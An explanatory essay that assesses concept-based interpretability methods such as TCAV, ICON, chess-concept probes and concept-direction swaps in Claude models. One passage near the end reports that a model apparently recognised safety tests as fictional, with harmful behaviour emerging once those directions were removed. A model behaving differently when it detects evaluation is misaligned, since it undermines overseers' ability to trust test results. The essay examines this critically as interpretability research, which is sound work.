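People may also accept a score because the concept's name matches what they already believe. This is a form of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits an existing view. Suppose a radiologist sees high scores for the finger joints and the wrist in a network used to assess children's development. This agrees with medical training, so the radiologist may conclude that the network works properly. But Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of such concepts in sound and faulty networks, so a radiologist reassured by the sound network's scores would have had no reason to object to the faulty network's scores.

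That comparison shows that familiar names can mislead, but the evidence on whether they mislead people in practice is indirect. In Müller's experiment, participants who agreed with the system that a scene was dangerous gave it an average rating of 44.3 when its concept was irrelevant, while those who disagreed gave it 40.7 even when the concept was precise. Agreement with the decision therefore affected ratings more than the quality of the explanation did. But Müller had asked participants to rate the system's whole performance and told them they could take the decision into account, so they were not necessarily biased in judging the concepts.

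A direct test would keep the score fixed and change only the concept's name. One group might see a score of 0.9 for "finger joints" and another the same score for "text in the corner", and both would say how much they trust the network. Some participants could also see example pictures that don't fit the name, to test whether people check the evidence. If people accepted "finger joints" as readily with the wrong pictures as with the right ones, they would be relying on the name rather than the pictures.

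### Clear explanations and correct conclusions

Many studies ask people whether they like or understand an explanation, which is easier than testing what they conclude from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite work in which people preferred concept explanations to heat maps and example images because concept explanations resemble the way people reason. But in Ramaswamy and colleagues' own experiment, people chose the right class hardly more often with concepts than with examples.

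Furby and colleagues found an even weaker connection between ratings and the content of an explanation. At the end, their blackjack players rated the explanations on a standard questionnaire, including whether the explanations had helped them understand causes. Players who saw only the accurate model's suggested moves gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, and the groups that saw concepts averaged between 0.74 and 0.78. A researcher who surveyed only the groups that saw concepts might have taken their scores as proof that the concepts made the model understandable.

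Confidence is also a poor guide to whether people understand an explanation, as Kim and colleagues found when people misread saliency maps. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking questions with a known answer. For example, after reading that "striped" has a high score for "zebra", a participant could predict how the network's output will change if the researchers remove the animal's stripes but leave the grass. The researchers could then make the edit and compare the prediction with the actual output. They should also allow "I can't tell from this score" as an answer, since it would often be correct when participants have only a TCAV score.

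## Uses in medicine, chess and language models

Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows in advance which concepts a network relies on. Researchers who use concepts to explain a medical or chess network therefore need other evidence, such as a specialist's opinion or the results of retraining the network or editing its activations. The explanation's credibility depends on that evidence and on who chose the concepts.

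### Grading diabetic eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). They tested only signs that doctors use in diagnosis, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. The scores therefore couldn't show whether the network also responded to something else, such as the make of the camera.

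At grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors associate with that grade and low for a sign they don't. This is reassuring but weak evidence. The signs of severe disease often occur together, so a CAV for one may point partly towards the others. Laser scars also show that a doctor has already treated the eye. A network that relied on these scars would match medical practice in this test but could still miss severe disease in untreated patients.

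At grade 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as expected, but so did HMA, a sign more common at grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases as grade 2. Kim and colleagues consider the two findings consistent, and suggest that TCAV may help experts understand and correct such errors.

However, the score for grade 1 concerns only the grade 1 logit. A high score for HMA means that a step towards HMA raises that logit, which by itself would make the network *less* likely to choose grade 2. HMA can explain the errors only if it raises the grade 2 logit more. Suppose *h* is the amount of HMA in a photograph and the logits are

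grade 1: 2 + *h*, grade 2: 1 + 3*h*.

Without HMA, the network correctly chooses grade 1, with a logit of 2 against 1 for grade 2. When *h* is 1, it wrongly chooses grade 2, by 4 to 3. If the logits were instead 2 + 3*h* for grade 1 and 1 + *h* for grade 2, HMA would increase grade 1's lead, making the error less likely, but the TCAV score for grade 1 would be the same.

Kim and colleagues consulted one doctor, who said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less importance for grade 1. Her opinion confirms that the score departs from medical practice, but not that HMA causes the errors, because medical training doesn't cover how a network computes its grades. Applying her correction literally could make the errors worse. In the example, removing *h* from the grade 1 logit lowers it from 3 to 2, while the logit for grade 2, the wrong grade, stays at 4. The correction has to reduce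 the effect of HMA on grade 2 instead.

Kim and colleagues did not test whether a correction reduced the errors. A simpler check would be to retouch images of mild cases to remove the HMA and count how many of the wrong grades fall from 2 to 1.

### Drinking and age in brain scans

Rane and colleagues ran follow-up tests on the two brain-scan networks they audited with ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among concepts. The scans came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each network, the researchers chose 30 concepts from the study's records, including income, mental and physical health, cognitive test results and scanner settings. They compared ICON with linear probes but left out TCAV because it could not score yes-or-no concepts and quantities on a common scale, so these cases provide only indirect evidence about TCAV.

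#### Binge drinking

ICON and the probes both ranked sex highly in the network that distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge. The probes also rated drinking itself, body mass index and a history of addiction as important, but ICON found that drinking explained almost nothing more in the final layer once sex was accounted for. A researcher who saw only the probe results might have hoped that the network had found traces of alcohol in the brain.

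Retraining on data in which sex and drinking no longer went together removed most of the network's advantage over guessing, which supports ICON's reading. So does a short calculation. In the original data, sex and drinking had a correlation of about 0.23. If half the participants were binge drinkers and half were men, someone who guessed from sex alone would be right

(1 + 0.23) / 2 = 61.5 per cent

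of the time. The original network, with a three-dimensional scan of each brain, was right 60.0 per cent of the time. A second network with a different design reached 61.2 per cent, and sex again had a large share of its final layer (46 per cent, compared with 40 in the first).

The retrained network still did slightly better than chance, and its accuracy varied by only about half a point between training runs. The scans may therefore contain a weak signal of drinking, or of something associated with it. Retraining cannot show which, because it tests what a new network can learn from the data when sex is no longer useful for prediction.

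#### Brain age

The second network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope to use the gap between estimated and actual age as a sign of disease. The gap would be misleading if the estimate depended on the scanner or on a person's income.

ICON attributed about 77 per cent of the variance in the estimates to actual age, and less than 1 per cent to the other concepts it credited. The probes ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex and reaction time. A probe at the final layer uses only the estimated age. Retired people are older, so a good age estimate helps predict who has retired, even if employment does not affect the estimate.

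Rane and colleagues took the five concepts other than age that each method ranked highest, eight in all, and applied two tests:

- *Breaking the link with age.* They selected participants among whom the concept no longer correlated with age, and compared the network's error with its error on a control group of the same ages. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its error should grow.
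- *Conditional dependence.* They tested whether the estimates still varied with the concept after accounting for actual age and the other seven concepts.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | Dependence test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.4% | 0.001 | not testable | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
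| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not testable | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was statistically significant. The dependence test detected three concepts, the same three ICON had ranked highest after age. Rane and colleagues conclude that the tests support ICON. The evidence for this is good in the case of sex, since neither test showed any sign that it mattered.

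The evidence is weaker for employment status, where the methods disagreed most. The first test could not be run because the youngest group contained no retired people. The dependence test and ICON both account for other concepts, unlike a probe, so some agreement between them is expected by design. The division between detected and undetected concepts is also less clear than it looks, since blood pressure missed the significance threshold, 0.00625 for eight tests, by only 0.0003.

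### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network, such as material advantage and king safety. They took most of these concepts from the formulas of a conventional chess program and trained linear models to predict their values from AlphaZero's activations. Many of the concepts became predictable as training progressed. This shows that they can be decoded from the activations, but not that AlphaZero uses them.

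A network can also play chess well when human concepts are hard to detect in its deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Their methods detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The network may have discarded the human concepts by the deeper layers, or combined them into forms that these methods could not detect.

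#### Searching for unfamiliar concepts

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which appeared as a journal article in 2025, looked for concepts that people did not already have. No user could collect examples of these, so an algorithm had to find them:

1. *Find directions.* AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game. The program compares the activations along the best continuation with those along a worse one, and looks for a direction that consistently separates them.
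2. *Check that another network can learn them.* An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trains on positions that express the concept strongly. The concept passes if this student then chooses the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.
3. *Check that they are new.* The program compares how well activations from human games and from AlphaZero's own games can reconstruct the direction. The concept passes if AlphaZero's games do it better.

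The researchers still chose the layer, the positions and the thresholds, but they did not choose or name the concepts. Each concept that passed consisted of a direction and a set of positions.

#### Teaching grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They first chose moves in a set of puzzles. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles that illustrated the concepts, without explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

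| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that people can learn the concepts. But the numbers are small: the percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by one puzzle. Together, the players would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This improvement is probably more than luck, but it doesn't show what they learned.

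The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style. After seeing a dozen of its solutions, a player might start to consider quiet moves or long-term sacrifices that most players would dismiss, and so match its choices more often whatever the concept. The grandmasters may also have become used to the puzzles, or had an easier second set. The researchers tested the machine student more strictly, by comparing its progress with training on unrelated positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. If a second group had studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about other concepts and improved less, the difference would be evidence that the concept itself mattered.

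Even that result would not show that a player and the network have the same concept. Suppose all the puzzles for one concept involve giving up a pawn to restrict the opponent's pieces. A player might learn "restrict the opponent", while AlphaZero's direction represents "keep the position closed". Both concepts lead to the same moves in these puzzles. To test for a difference, researchers could ask the players to describe what they learned, find positions where the descriptions imply different moves, and check which move AlphaZero plays. Until someone does this, the improvement shows only that the examples taught the players something useful for predicting AlphaZero's moves. That is still notable, because the players were already among the best in the world.

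### Concept directions in language models

With language models, researchers can name a direction, change the activation along it, and read what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, which also published the work.

The researchers use the model's vocabulary as their list of concepts, instead of choosing a list and collecting examples. Each direction is named after the word it makes more likely. At its last step, a language model gives every word (or fragment of a word) a logit. To find the direction for "spider", the researchers calculate how quickly the logit for "spider", both as the next word and as a later one, changes with each number in an earlier activation. They then average these gradients over a thousand texts. They call this technique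 the *Jacobian lens*.

Naming a direction after its effect on an output reverses the order of TCAV, where the user names a direction after its examples and then measures its effect on an output. If a direction is called "spider" because it affects the logit for "spider", finding that this logit is sensitive to the direction proves nothing. Informative tests measure the direction's effect on other outputs.

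#### Swapping two concepts

In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Although neither the sentence nor the answer, "8", mentions spiders, "spider" was among the words whose directions were most active at intermediate layers.

The researchers then swapped the amounts of the activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". In a simple case, where the two directions are at right angles, an activation with 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would have 0.5 along "spider" and 3 along "ant" after the swap, and the rest of it would stay the same.

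A sensitivity score could have shown only that a small step away from "spider" lowers the logit for "8", which almost any damage to the activation might also do. The swap makes a larger change and tests a more specific prediction, because the model has to produce the right answer for a different animal. In 50 such questions, the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time. The rate was the same for the larger Opus 4.5, but 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

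The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", so the swap could change the answer without affecting any reasoning about animals. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swaps took effect in earlier layers than the answer swaps, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number.

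#### Information that is present but unused

The same technique shows that a model can use a decodable concept for some tasks but not others, even on the same text. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, among other languages, and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

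"Spanish" could be read from the activations about equally well in all these tasks, so a probe would have given the same result each time. Only the intervention showed that the direction mattered for some tasks and not for others. The model must have used information about the language to continue in Spanish, but apparently not through the "Spanish" direction. The experiment covered only eight passages, though the difference between the tasks was large.

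#### What still depends on the name

The answer "6" fits "ant", but also "insect" or "bee". To check whether a direction is named correctly, researchers need several questions whose answers would differ depending on which name is right. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, for example of France for China, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. If the direction represented only "a place whose capital is Beijing", the model's answer about the continent might not change.

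Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers without these directions, or because it represents them in a different direction from the one for the number word. A failed swap therefore does not show that a model ignores a concept. The technique also misses concepts that have no single word in the vocabulary, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

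The word directions also make up only a small part of how the model represents a concept. Some questions have an unspoken step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. The researchers built a separate direction for this step from many prompts that implied the same country, and word directions accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the rest from affecting the word directions in later layers. This is good evidence that the smaller part accounts for most of the effect on these answers, but it does not show what the larger part represents.

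The names given to directions matter most when they are used to draw conclusions about a model's motives. In some safety tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared among the active directions, and removing those directions could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign that the model recognised the test. But "fictional" could also appear if the model had only taken a document for a story. Researchers could distinguish these explanations using realistic tests that contain no fiction and stories that are not tests. They would also need to show that removing other, equally active directions does not change the behaviour, since any large edit may weaken a model's usual restraint.

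#### Outside scrutiny

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work and published their comments, which it describes as independent perspectives in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers and that the report was still changing, partly in response. Their questions may well have improved the report, but this kind of exchange is closer to peer review than to an independent repetition of the experiments.

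People outside Anthropic can repeat the method on models whose weights are public. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* includes a small example of the technique running on one such model. Testing whether the success rates also hold on open models would require a large set of swaps on several of them, with the expected answers written down beforehand.
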